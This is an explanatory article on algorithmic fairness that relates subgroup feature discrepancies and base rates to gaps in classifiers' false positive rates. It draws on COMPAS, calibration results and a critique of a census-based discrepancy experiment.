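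Even without reversed outcomes, a small discrepancy can accompany a large FPR gap if true negatives are rare. Suppose both subgroups have the same outcome relationship, and 90% of each has a profile that always leads to a positive outcome. The other 10% of the first subgroup has a profile with a 40% chance of a positive outcome, and the other 10% of the second has a profile with a 60% chance. The discrepancy is only 0.10. But at a threshold of 0.5, the classifier predicts a positive outcome for none of the first subgroup's true negatives and all of the second's, so the FPR gap is 100 points. When the outcome relationship is the same, the FPR gap is at most the discrepancy divided by the larger of the two subgroups' shares of true negatives. This limit is useful if most outcomes are negative, but here the larger share is only 6%, so the limit is above 100 points.

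### Predicting the subgroup and the 80% rule

The best-known early guarantee of this kind concerns selection rates. US employment regulators use an 80% rule as a guide to disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking process that produces very different results for different groups. A process breaks the rule if one group's selection rate is no more than 80% of the other's. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) asked whether an outsider who has the data but not the employer's algorithm can rule out a violation.

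Their test trains a model to predict the subgroup and measures the model's balanced error rate, the average of its error rates for the two subgroups. Random guessing gives ½. Let β be the share of the disadvantaged subgroup that a process selects. If the process only just breaks the rule, it selects 1.25β of the other subgroup, a difference of β/4. Treating its decisions as guesses at the subgroup gives a balanced error rate of ½ − β/8. If the best model's balanced error rate is higher than this, no process that selects a share β of the disadvantaged subgroup can break the rule.

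For β = 40%, the best model's balanced error must be above 0.45, which corresponds to a total variation distance below 0.10. For β = 4%, it must be above 0.495, so the subgroups must be almost indistinguishable. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee becomes empty as β approaches zero. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) similarly notes that one cannot rule out disparate impact, even from a balanced error of ½, without knowing how often a classifier selects people.

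Feldman and colleagues tried the test on German credit records, US census incomes and the exam results of 118 firefighters. For each dataset, they also made 20 altered versions in which the subgroups' features were more alike, and they trained three types of classifier. Only a few datasets, all close to the cut-off, passed the test but still broke the rule, probably because of errors in estimating β. So the test works for its purpose, but it wasn't designed to detect gaps in error rates. The dataset with reversed outcomes would pass because the classifier flags half of each subgroup, even though the FPRs are 10% and 90%. The dataset with different base rates would fail, even though it has no FPR gap.

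### Treating subgroups as domains

Another line of theory began with the question of what happens when a classifier trained on one kind of data, such as one group of users' email, goes to work on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the two kinds of data the source and the target. If we treat the larger subgroup as the source and the smaller as the target, their first theorem becomes

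error in smaller ≤ error in larger + 2 × TV + D

where TV compares the features of everyone in the two subgroups, and D is the average difference between their outcome relationships. "Error" here means the share of all cases that the classifier gets wrong, so the theorem does not separate false positives from false negatives.

In the dataset with reversed outcomes, the larger subgroup's error is 10%, the features don't differ, and D is 0.8. The theorem's ceiling for the smaller subgroup is therefore 90%, which equals its actual error. In the dataset with different base rates, the ceiling is 0.10 + 0.96 + 0.28 = 1.34, or 134%. The 0.96 counts total variation twice. Counting it once would be enough for the proof, but the ceiling would still be 86%, while the actual error is 10%.

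Ben-David and colleagues object that total variation is hard to estimate from samples and that it includes sets of feature values no realistic classifier would flag. They replace it with a distance that considers only the sets that some classifier in a chosen family, such as linear classifiers, can flag. This distance also gives a tighter upper bound on the FPR gap if it compares only people whose true label is negative and the classifier is known to come from that family. The distance that Němeček and colleagues propose can be used similarly for rules that flag everyone who fits one simple description, but not for classifiers in general.

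To estimate the restricted distance, one trains a helper model from the same family and uses its best accuracy rather than its AUC, which can be 0.5 even when error rates differ greatly. In the earlier example, where two answers always match in one subgroup and never in the other, logistic regression cannot exceed an AUC of 0.5. If this pattern holds among true negatives, a logistic regression that flags only people who answer yes to both questions flags half the true negatives in one subgroup and none in the other, a gap of 50 percentage points. With equal numbers from each subgroup, the helper's best accuracy is 75%, which gives a ceiling of 50 percentage points on the gap.

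The restricted distance is easier to estimate than total variation, but the guarantee is still loose. For a linear classifier with ten features and 10,000 people from each subgroup, Ben-David and colleagues' full theorem adds about 60 percentage points to the upper bound on the smaller subgroup's error rate to allow for chance, at 95% confidence. The theorem also replaces D with the best single classifier's combined error on the two subgroups. That error is small only if one classifier works well for both, and checking this requires outcomes from both subgroups.

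### When similar features mean more errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a floor on errors, and in it a smaller feature discrepancy makes matters worse:

error in one subgroup + error in the other ≥ base-rate difference − TV

If a classifier flags 50% of a subgroup whose base rate is 20%, at least 30% of its decisions there must be wrong. In general, a subgroup's selection rate can differ from its base rate by no more than its error rate. The two subgroups' selection rates can differ from each other by no more than the total variation distance between their feature distributions. If the base rates differ by more than that distance, the two error rates must add up to at least the excess. For example, with base rates of 20% and 80% and identical feature distributions, the error rates must add up to at least 60%, so at least one of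 them is 30% or more. This minimum applies only to the sum, so it doesn't determine which subgroup has the higher error rate, or whether the rates differ at all.

Zhao and Gordon tested the theorem's consequences on census data, with a neural network that predicted which people earned more than $50,000. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 19.7 points. The ordinary network's selection rates differed by 18.9 points. The theorem also holds with this difference in place of total variation, which gives a floor of 0.8 points for the sum of the two groups' error rates. The measured sum was 27.5 points. They then trained the network so that its internal features would reveal as little as possible about a person's sex. At the strongest setting, the difference in selection rates fell to 2.8 points, the floor rose to 16.9 and the measured sum rose to 36.0.

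The gap in overall error between men and women barely changed, from 11.5 points to 11.2, so subgroups with more similar features may not have more similar error rates. Zhao and Gordon prove an upper bound on that gap, but the bound includes noise and differences in how features relate to the outcome, as well as total variation.

Matching the groups' feature distributions within each outcome avoids the conflict. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the class-conditional discrepancy is zero for both true negatives and true positives, every classifier has equal FPRs and equal FNRs across groups, and the lower bound on the sum of the errors no longer applies. The selection rates may still differ, but by no more than the base rates do. The dataset with different base rates is an example, with selection rates 48 points apart and base rates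 60 points apart.

### Newer bounds and real data

Recent work has mostly tried to make ceilings more reliable. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider a data owner who wants to limit the selection gap of every model that others might build. They found that earlier theoretical ceilings were typically too loose to be practical. Their method transforms the features, trains a model to recover the subgroup from the result, and uses held-out people to put a confidence limit on the largest possible selection gap. If that limit is above the owner's chosen limit, the method returns no solution. In tests on three real datasets, it kept gaps within the chosen limits with the required probability. The guarantee assumes the best possible model for recovering the subgroup, which can only be approximated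 in practice. Conditioning on the outcome extends the approach to error rates.

*Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds* (2024) reports a tighter fit for a different quantity, the highest accuracy a classifier can reach when its error gaps must stay below a given size. It calculates this limit from estimated total variation. On the COMPAS reoffending data, census incomes and law school records, the calculated limits were just above the accuracy of three existing fair classifiers. However, the estimate of total variation comes from a restricted class of functions and tends to be too low, so the true limits may be higher than the calculated ones.

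Luo, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness Guarantees in Equitable Deep Learning*, calculate how far each racial group's average loss can exceed the overall average when a network looks for macular degeneration in eye scans. The limit is 0.41 of the largest possible loss for Asian patients and 0.72 for Black patients. If the loss counts mistakes, these limits allow error rates 41 and 72 percentage points above the overall rate, so they exclude very little. The proof is also faulty for such a loss, because it assumes that the loss changes gradually with the features, but a prediction switches abruptly from right to wrong when a case crosses the threshold. The features also come from the trained network, so these figures would not be available before training.

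Small samples loosen guarantees further. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) gives an upper bound on how far a selection gap measured on the training data can differ from the gap on new people. The bound includes the term 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the subgroup sizes. With 1,000 people, this term is about five times as large when the subgroups have 950 and 50 people as when they have 500 each.

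Averaging over classifiers, instead of considering only the worst one, gives a result closer to a forecast. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) studies models that process speech, whose internal features can mix what a person says with the sound of their voice. It proves that the average squared difference between two groups' outputs grows with the amount of voice information that leaks into the features used for the task. The average is over random linear classifiers and random directions of difference between the groups. A trained classifier, however, is fitted to whatever predicts the outcome rather than chosen at random. What predicts the outcome may coincide with the difference between the subgroups or be unrelated to it.

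## How unequal outcome rates produce unequal false positive rates

Even without knowing anything about two subgroups' features, an analyst who knows how often the outcome occurs in each (its base rate) can guess which will have more false positives, because base rates and error rates are arithmetically linked.

### One equation for four rates

The link involves the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that turn out positive (64% for the appointment clinic's older patients).

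Take a subgroup with base rate p. The classifier flags a share 1 − FNR of its positives, so true positives make up p(1 − FNR) of the subgroup. False positives make up (1 − p)FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive, so

(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by 1 − p gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two subgroups of 1,000 people each have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3. In the first, the base rate is 50%, so the classifier flags 350 of the 500 positives. Those are 70% of all flags, so the classifier also wrongly flags 150 of the 500 negatives, an FPR of 30%. In the second, the base rate is 25%, so the classifier flags 175 of the 250 positives and wrongly flags 75 of the 750 negatives, an FPR of 10%. The second subgroup has a lower FPR because it has fewer wrong flags and more negatives.

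Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain a public dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims can be true. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With these unequal base rates and equal PPVs, the two groups cannot have both equal FPRs and equal FNRs.

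If the PPVs and FNRs had been equal, these base rates would have made the FPR 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. A regression by Chouldechova implies FPRs of about 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, a ratio of 1.9. This ratio is higher than 1.6 because Black defendants also had a lower FNR. Equalising the FPRs while holding the PPV for Black defendants at 59%, the same as for white defendants, would have raised the FNR for Black defendants to about 70%.

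The identity holds for every classifier that flags at least one true positive, but an analyst can't forecast false positive rates from it alone because it also requires the PPV and FNR, which nobody knows before training.

### Calibrated scores

Calibration within each subgroup is a more realistic assumption than equal PPVs. It means, for example, that 30% of people with a score of 0.3 turn out positive in both subgroups. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) shows that ordinary training tends to produce this calibration even when nothing requires it. The paper compares a score's error with that of the best possible score, which uses both the features and subgroup membership. With squared error, the average departure from calibration is at most four times the square root of the difference between the two errors. That difference can stay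 large if membership matters for the outcome and the features don't reveal membership.

Calibrated scores can still give subgroups unequal PPVs. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, note that even true probabilities generally give unequal PPVs once a single threshold turns them into decisions. A subgroup's PPV is the average probability among its members above the threshold, and one subgroup may have more people far above it.

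The following invented scores are calibrated in two subgroups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 50% and 30%.

| Score | People, 50% subgroup | Of whom negative | People, 30% subgroup | Of whom negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 180 | 400 | 360 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 140 | 350 | 245 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 150 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 60 | 50 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 20 | 50 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 700 |

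If the classifier flags everyone with a score of at least 0.5, it wrongly flags 180 of the 500 negatives in the first subgroup and 95 of the 700 in the second, so the false positive rates are 36% and 14%. The positive predictive values are 70% and 62%. The false positive rates differ even though a given score means the same thing in both subgroups, because the first has more people above the threshold and fewer negatives in the denominator.

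Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if a score is calibrated within each subgroup, the subgroups can have equal average scores among both true negatives and true positives only if their base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. In the table, the subgroups' average scores are 0.34 and 0.23 among true negatives and 0.66 and 0.46 among true positives.

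Liu and colleagues put a minimum on these differences. For each person, take the average score of people with the same outcome in the same subgroup, and measure how far it is from the average for everyone with that outcome. For the best possible score, the average of these distances is at least

noise × average distance of a subgroup's base rate from the overall base rate

where noise is the share of the outcome's variance that the features and membership leave unexplained. In the example, noise is 0.69 and each base rate is 0.10 from the overall rate of 0.40, so the minimum is 0.069. The actual value is the same. The base rates are available before training, but estimating the noise takes a good model.

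They also trained logistic regressions on census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. With more training data, people with the same score came closer to having the same chance of earning that much, whichever subgroup they were in. But among people with the same actual outcome, the differences in average score between subgroups did not shrink. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore won't remove a gap that comes from base rates.

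### Moving the threshold

The size of the FPR gap depends on where the threshold falls, so the results about average scores aren't enough to determine it. Here are the error rates for the same 2,000 people at four thresholds.

| Threshold | FPR, 50% subgroup | FPR, 30% subgroup | FPR gap | FNR, 50% subgroup | FNR, 30% subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 64% | 49% | 15 points | 4% | 13% |
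| 0.5 | 36% | 14% | 22 points | 16% | 48% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 3% | 13 points | 36% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 1% | 3 points | 64% | 85% |

Every row uses the same data, so any discrepancy computed from the data is the same in every row. The total variation distance between the subgroups' scores is 0.35 across all people and 0.22 among people whose actual outcome is negative. The FPR gap therefore cannot exceed 0.22 for any rule based on these scores, but only the threshold of 0.5 produces a gap that large.

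The first subgroup's FPR is 1.3 times the second's at a threshold of 0.3 and 5.6 times at 0.9, even though the difference in points is smallest at 0.9. A claim that some measure predicts "larger gaps" may therefore hold for differences but not for ratios.

*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (Menghani, McFowland and Neill, 2023) gives an extreme case. Every member of one group has a 51% risk of reoffending, and every member of the other has a 49% risk. The scores are exactly right, but a threshold of 50% produces FPRs of 100% and 0%, so a two-point difference in base rates leads to the largest possible gap. There would be no gap at a threshold of 48%, where the classifier would flag everyone, or at 52%, where it would flag nobody.

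Real scores are more spread out, so the gap usually changes less abruptly. ProPublica's analysis counted scores above 4 as high-risk. Chouldechova also found substantial gaps in both error rates at a cutoff of 7, which some critics of the analysis suggested because they thought 4 was too low.

### When the higher base rate means the higher FPR

In the invented example, the subgroup with the higher base rate has the higher FPR at all four thresholds. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) proves that this always happens under two assumptions.

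The first assumption is a weak form of calibration. People with the same score must have the same outcome rate in both subgroups, and that rate must rise with the score. The score need not be a probability, so the COMPAS scale of 1 to 10 could qualify. The second assumption is the monotone likelihood ratio property, which concerns the share of each subgroup that has a given score. The higher-rate subgroup's share divided by the lower-rate subgroup's share must never fall as the score rises. In the example, the ratios are 0.5, 0.57, 1.33, 4 and 4. Two normal distributions with the same spread also have this property.

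Under these assumptions, the higher-rate subgroup has a higher selection rate, a higher FPR and a lower FNR at every threshold except trivial ones, such as one that flags everyone. Its PPV is at least as high as the other subgroup's, and its negative predictive value, the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative, is no higher. The PPVs can be equal if the likelihood ratio is constant above the threshold. In the example, both PPVs are 80% at a threshold of 0.7.

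Camp also gives minimum sizes for the gaps, as ratios. At least one of these two must hold:

FPR(higher) / FPR(lower) ≥ (1 − p(lower)) / (1 − p(higher))

FNR(lower) / FNR(higher) ≥ p(higher) / p(lower)

where "higher" and "lower" refer to the subgroups' base rates. In the example, the minimum ratios are 1.4 for the FPR and 1.67 for the FNR. At a threshold of 0.3, the FPR ratio is only 1.3, but the FNR ratio is 3.3. At 0.9, the FNR ratio is 1.3 and the FPR ratio is 5.6. An analyst who cares only about false positives thus gets a guaranteed direction but no guaranteed size.

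Camp checked the theorem on the COMPAS data. The scores were approximately calibrated by race, and the ratio of Black to white shares rose with the score. When scores of 5 or more counted as high-risk, both inequalities held. With base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, the minimum ratio of their false positive rates is 1.24, so if the white rate is 23%, the Black rate must be at least 29%. The actual Black rate was about 45%, so the minimum was a poor estimate.

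This is one dataset, but Camp cites evidence that models of lending, police searches and law school admissions also have the monotone likelihood ratio property. Both assumptions are about a model's scores, so checking them before the final classifier exists would require a preliminary model. The paper advises against using the results to set expected ranges for disparities. For forecasting, the results are mainly useful for predicting the direction of the gap.

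### When base rates do not force a gap

When a score is calibrated in each subgroup and prediction is imperfect, unequal base rates force a gap in error rates. Error rates can still be equal when the features have the same distribution within each outcome class and the classifier isn't given the subgroup as an input. The earlier dataset meets these conditions, and both subgroups have an FPR of 10% despite base rates of 20% and 80%. The first result doesn't apply there because the score isn't calibrated in each subgroup. Among people with a score of 0.9, 69% are positive in one subgroup and 97% in the other.

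COMPAS scores are calibrated by race but not by sex, so an analyst can't assume that calibration for one grouping holds for another. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time.

Calibration forces only a gap in average scores between the subgroups, so their error rates can still be equal at a particular threshold. If the classifier in the earlier dataset used the subgroup as an input, its calibrated scores would be 0.03 and 0.69 in the subgroup with the lower base rate and 0.31 and 0.97 in the other. A threshold of 0.5 would still give FPRs of 10% in both, but a threshold of 0.2 would give 10% in the first subgroup and 100% in the second. Camp's theorem does not apply here because the likelihood ratio goes up and down as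 the score rises.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show how to construct calibrated scores that give equal error rates. For a chosen threshold t, they look for a classifier with equal error rates whose PPV is at least t and whose negative predictive value is above 1 − t in each subgroup. If one exists, some calibrated score produces it at that threshold. They applied the method to COMPAS at a threshold of 0.54 and removed the racial gaps in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. This required randomly reassigning some scores, and the PPVs had to differ, as the identity requires. Nothing in ordinary training favors such a score, so an analyst shouldn't expect training alone to remove the gap.

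### Unfair, or only different risks?

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that such gaps reflect the distribution of risk more than the quality of decisions, which they judge by whether people at the same risk get the same decision. The FPR depends on people far from the threshold as well as those near it, a problem economists call infra-marginality. Suppose police begin arresting many more Black people for minor drug offences, and the courts release them all before trial because their risk of violence is low. The FPR for Black defendants falls because there are more true negatives and no more false positives, even though the policy has arguably harmed Black people.

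They also argue that a group can have a higher FPR even when the information about it is no poorer. In their model of violent reoffending in Broward County, the AUC (the chance that a random reoffender gets a higher score than a random non-reoffender) was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. They could equalise the FPRs by discarding information about Black defendants, but this would lower that group's AUC to 0.57, little better than guessing.

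Using different thresholds for each group can also equalise the rates. If the best common threshold for detention is a 25% risk, the least harmful way to equalise FPRs uses thresholds of 17% and 31%. The paper's text gives 17% as the threshold for Black defendants, but theirs must be the higher one for their FPR to fall, and the discussion that follows assumes this. Courts would then detain some white defendants who should go free and release some higher-risk Black defendants, whose victims would often be in their own communities. The philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal FPRs are neither necessary nor sufficient for fair procedure.

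Other researchers focus on the people who are wrongly flagged. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people in the higher-scoring group whose true outcome is negative have done nothing to deserve their higher scores. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate (FPR) receive an average extra penalty equal to that amount times the FPR gap. If the rating adds a year and the gap is about 21 percentage points, as with COMPAS, the average extra penalty is about two and a half months. Differences in criminal history explain only part of this gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

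Menghani and colleagues accept that different risks can justify different error rates, but not that a two-point difference in risk justifies a 100-point gap in error rates. Their rule allows a gap in false positive rates of up to λ times the difference in average risk among true negatives. The user chooses λ by weighing the harms of false positives, false negatives and unequal error rates. If λ is zero, the false positive rates must be equal. A very large λ allows almost any gap in which the lower-risk group has the lower rate.

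The appeal to a common threshold can also be disputed. In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, rather than those of disadvantaged groups. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen notes that we don't consider a lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and so questions whether algorithmic fairness can be about calibration alone.

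The infra-marginality argument gives a convincing reason not to treat an FPR gap as proof that a classifier is faulty or prejudiced. It doesn't show that the gap is harmless, because people who are wrongly flagged suffer the consequences whatever its cause. Both sides also rely on recorded outcomes. Chouldechova warns that many offenders are never caught, and if the chance of being caught differs by race, the base rates of 51% and 39% may be misleading.

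## The census experiment on discrepancy and false positives

Yuan and colleagues' measure, cosine discrepancy, compares how two subgroups are spread over the profiles that latent class analysis finds. They also checked it against a classifier's false positive rates. They posted the paper in May 2024 and issued its fourth version on 3 July 2025, and it was on the programme of the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in Rome that summer. An earlier version compared the classifier's accuracy across subgroups, while the current one compares false positive rates.

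### Two surveys and a census

The method grew out of a Heriot-Watt University project on how minority ethnic people in the UK experience digital housing, health and energy services. UKRI, the public research funder, lists the project as *Protecting Minority Ethnic Communities Online (PRIME)*. The method set Chinese respondents apart from the other ethnic groups in both England and Scotland when applied to three questions from the project's survey. Yuan and colleagues suspect that language is the main reason, since 30% of the Chinese respondents in England (19 of 63) lacked proficiency in English.

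They next used questions on housing, harassment and money from the Centre on the Dynamics of Ethnicity's *Evidence for Equality National Survey*, which questioned about 14,200 people in 2021. The discrepancies between six ethnic groups in England were all tiny, and the largest was 0.023, between Indian and Bangladeshi respondents. Neither survey application involved a classifier, so neither provides evidence about error rates.

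The census experiment used small areas as its cases because individual census records were not available. For 31,810 areas, with about 1,500 residents each on average, Yuan and colleagues took the 2021 census answers on type of central heating, general health, whether homes have enough bedrooms, and household deprivation. They sorted the areas into five subgroups by the share of residents from minority ethnic groups, then computed the discrepancy between each pair of subgroups.

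The discrepancy rises steadily with the difference in ethnic make-up. It is 0.49, 0.68, 0.86 and 0.93 between the areas with under 20% minority residents and the other four bands, in order of increasing minority share. Between the two bands with the most minority residents, it is only 0.04.

Yuan and colleagues checked these cosine discrepancies against the Index of Multiple Deprivation 2019. *The English Indices of Deprivation 2019 Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that this official index ranks every small area in England from most to least deprived and divides the ranking into ten equal groups, or deciles. Yuan and colleagues calculated the share of each band's areas in each decile and used those shares to compute a second set of cosine discrepancies. They take the correlation of 0.98 between the two sets as verification that the method is reliable.

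Some of that agreement was built in, because the census answers and the index partly measure the same things. According to the *IoD2019 Technical Report*, the index counts overcrowded households and houses without central heating, and takes both from the 2011 census. Two of the four census subjects are therefore close to later measurements of the same things. The correlation shows that the latent classes preserve the information about deprivation in the census answers, but it is weaker evidence that the method finds inequality that nobody had already measured.

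The paper also reports a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷ for the correlation, which is far too small. The calculation treats all 25 cells of the two five-by-five tables as separate observations, although each pair of bands appears twice and five cells compare a band with itself. Dropping the repeats and self-comparisons leaves ten pairs, and the correlation is still 0.98. But these pairs are not independent, because they come from only five bands. A permutation test that shuffles the bands has only 120 possible orders, so its p-value cannot be below 1/120, or about 0.8%.

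### Which areas the classifier wrongly calls "not deprived"

For the classification task, Yuan and colleagues divided the index in half, labelling deciles 1 to 5 "deprived" and deciles 6 to 10 "not deprived" (the positive class). They trained a logistic regression to predict this label from the census answers, using ten random splits of the data with 80% of the areas for training and 20% for testing.

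A false positive here is a deprived area that the classifier labels "not deprived". A government that used such a classifier to decide where to send help would overlook these areas. The table gives the average FPR in each band. The base rates are calculated from the paper's appendix, which lists how many areas each band has and how they are spread over the deciles.

| Minority ethnic share | Areas | Discrepancy from the 0–20% band | Base rate ("not deprived") | FPR |
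|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 26,273 | – | 56.1% | 12.25% |
| 20–40% | 3,592 | 0.49 | 25.1% | 7.10% |
| 40–60% | 1,229 | 0.68 | 17.5% | 4.21% |
| 60–80% | 591 | 0.86 | 9.1% | 0.90% |
| 80–100% | 125 | 0.93 | 3.2% | 0% |

The two bands with the largest discrepancy also have the largest gap in FPR, 12.25 percentage points. The classifier misses deprived areas most often where few residents belong to minorities. The paper's prose swaps the two extreme bands, but the order in its table is the plausible one, because nearly all areas in the top band are deprived and a classifier is unlikely to label any of them otherwise.

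In this test, the classifier overlooked deprivation mostly in areas with fewer minority residents. The discrepancy of 0.93 could not have been used to predict which band would be treated worse. Yuan and colleagues reason that discrepancies in data can reflect inequality, and that a model trained on such data may then treat disadvantaged groups unfairly. That reasoning might lead someone to expect the classifier to overlook deprivation mostly in areas with many minority residents.

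The size of the discrepancy also can't be converted directly into percentage points of FPR gap. Between the extreme bands, the discrepancy is close to its maximum of 1, while the FPR gap is about an eighth of its maximum. A straight line through the ten pairs rises by roughly 11 points of FPR gap per unit of discrepancy. There is no reason to expect the same slope on another dataset, with a different label, or even with a different threshold.

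The 0% for the top band is based on few cases. The band has 125 areas, of which 121 are deprived, so one test split contains about 24 deprived areas. If the true FPR were as high as in the 0–20% band, a single split would still show no false positives about 4% of the time. Together, the ten splits will have tested roughly 108 of the 121 areas at least once, but seeing no errors among them would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. The next band's 0.90% amounts to about one false positive per split. The order of the last two bands is therefore uncertain, although both are clearly far below the first.

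The label's cut-off is arbitrary. It counts areas as deprived down to rank 16,422, but according to the FAQ document, no definitive line separates deprived areas from others. The technical report says that the index distinguishes well between deprived areas but not between less deprived ones, and the cut-off is in the middle of the ranking, where this weaker range begins. The label is also older than the features, since the index's income and employment data come from the tax year 2015/16. A classifier given 2021 census answers is therefore reconstructing a past ranking rather than forecasting deprivation.

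The bands also group areas rather than people, so an FPR of 12.25% for mostly white areas is not an FPR for white people. *English indices of deprivation 2025* (2025), which updates the index, warns that many deprived people live in areas that are not deprived, and vice versa.

### Base rates put the bands in the same order

Yuan and colleagues do not directly report how closely the discrepancy follows the FPR gap over all the pairs, or whether something simpler would have done as well. Their tables contain enough data to work out both. The figures that follow are calculated from those tables and are not results that Yuan and colleagues report.

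The five bands make ten pairs, which can be ranked by discrepancy and by FPR gap. The agreement between the two rankings can then be scored, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

| How the pairs are ranked | Rank correlation with the FPR gap |
|---|---|
| Cosine discrepancy | 0.98 |
| Difference in base rate | 0.96 |
| Number of bands apart | 0.88 |

The discrepancy predicts differences in FPR extremely well, but so does the difference in base rate, which takes one subtraction and no latent classes. The gap between 0.96 and 0.98 comes from a couple of pairs changing places, and with only five bands it can't show that one predictor is better than the other. Just counting how many bands apart two groups are, without using the data, gives 0.88. As the minority share rises from band to band, the base rate falls, the features drift further from those of the first band, the bands shrink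 and the FPR drops, so any quantity that changes steadily along this scale would look like a good predictor.

Base rates matter here, which is unsurprising because a higher base rate often brings a higher FPR. But the census inputs make it especially hard to separate the two explanations, because one input is close to being the label. ONS, the national statistics office, defines household deprivation by four characteristics: education (nobody has reached a certain level of qualification), employment, health, and housing (overcrowding, a shared dwelling or no central heating). The index's domains for employment, education and health carry 49.5% of its total weight, not counting anything related to housing. ONS urges caution in reading its variable as a direct measure of deprivation, and the variable and the index use different definitions. Still, they overlap so much that the input must be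 strongly related to the label.

This affects the discrepancy as well as the classifier. If household deprivation matched the label exactly, the total variation distance between two bands on that feature alone would equal the difference in their base rates, which is 0.53 for the extreme bands. Cosine discrepancy, which uses latent classes, would give a different number but reflect the same difference. A measure that uses only features is meant to add information beyond the outcomes, but when one feature nearly repeats the outcome, a difference in features is almost the same thing as a difference in base rates.

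Different base rates alone could still not have produced the FPR gap in a classifier that doesn't see which band an area is in. The deprived areas themselves must differ between bands, and the appendix suggests one way they do. In the 0–20% band, 23% of deprived areas are in decile 5, right next to the cut-off, compared with 14%, 11%, 9% and 2% in the other bands. Deprived areas with few minority residents are thus more often borderline cases, which are the easiest to misclassify as "not deprived".

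This can't be the full explanation, because the 40–60% and 60–80% bands have similar shares of borderline areas (11% and 9%) but FPRs of 4.21% and 0.90%. Over the ten pairs, the difference in borderline share has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the FPR gap, lower than the other measures. However, it describes the areas whose true label is negative, which are the only ones used to calculate the FPR. The cosine discrepancy is computed on all areas in a band, so it also reflects that some bands have many more deprived areas than others.

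In these data, a large discrepancy went with a large gap in false positives, and the ranking was nearly perfect. We cannot tell from the fixed bands whether the discrepancy helped predict the gap once the base rates were known.

### Five groups of equal size

The first fixed band contains 83% of all areas and the last contains 0.4%, so differences in size could account for some of the pattern. Yuan and colleagues therefore also divided the areas into five equal-sized groups, again in order of minority ethnic share, and ran the test with a neural network as well as logistic regression.

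Each group has about 6,362 areas, so the first four groups fit entirely inside the old 0–20% band. Group 5 contains every area with a minority share of 20% or more, plus about 825 areas just below 20%. It is the only group that differs much from the others in ethnic make-up.

Group 5 is also the only group with a clearly different FPR. With logistic regression on the full data, the FPR is 12.6% in group 3, 12.3% in group 4 and 6.0% in group 5. In all six versions of the test that the paper lists, group 5's rate is about half that of groups 3 and 4. The groups are equally large, so group size cannot explain the difference. The same pattern appears with both logistic regression and the neural network.

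The discrepancy ranks the pairs less well than before. For logistic regression on the full data, its rank correlation with the FPR gap is 0.71 over the ten pairs, but this is due to group 5. The four pairs that include group 5 have the largest FPR gaps. A measure that ranked those four above the other six, with random order within each set, would have an average rank correlation of 0.73. Among the six pairs without group 5, the cosine discrepancy has a rank correlation of only 0.20.

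Yuan and colleagues observe that in groups 2 to 4 the FPR rises with the group's discrepancy from group 5, and conclude that their method "effectively quantifies the discrepancies between different groups". But the differences in FPR are too small to establish this trend. With logistic regression on the full data, groups 3 and 4 are 0.3 percentage points apart, while the standard deviation of each group's FPR across splits is 1.3 to 1.8 points. In one of the six versions, group 4 has a higher FPR than group 3.

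Groups 1 to 4 have similar features and similar FPRs, so the small discrepancies measured for all of them are broadly right. The measure also identified the one group with a different error rate. It didn't rank the small differences among the other groups, but perhaps no measure could have with this much noise.

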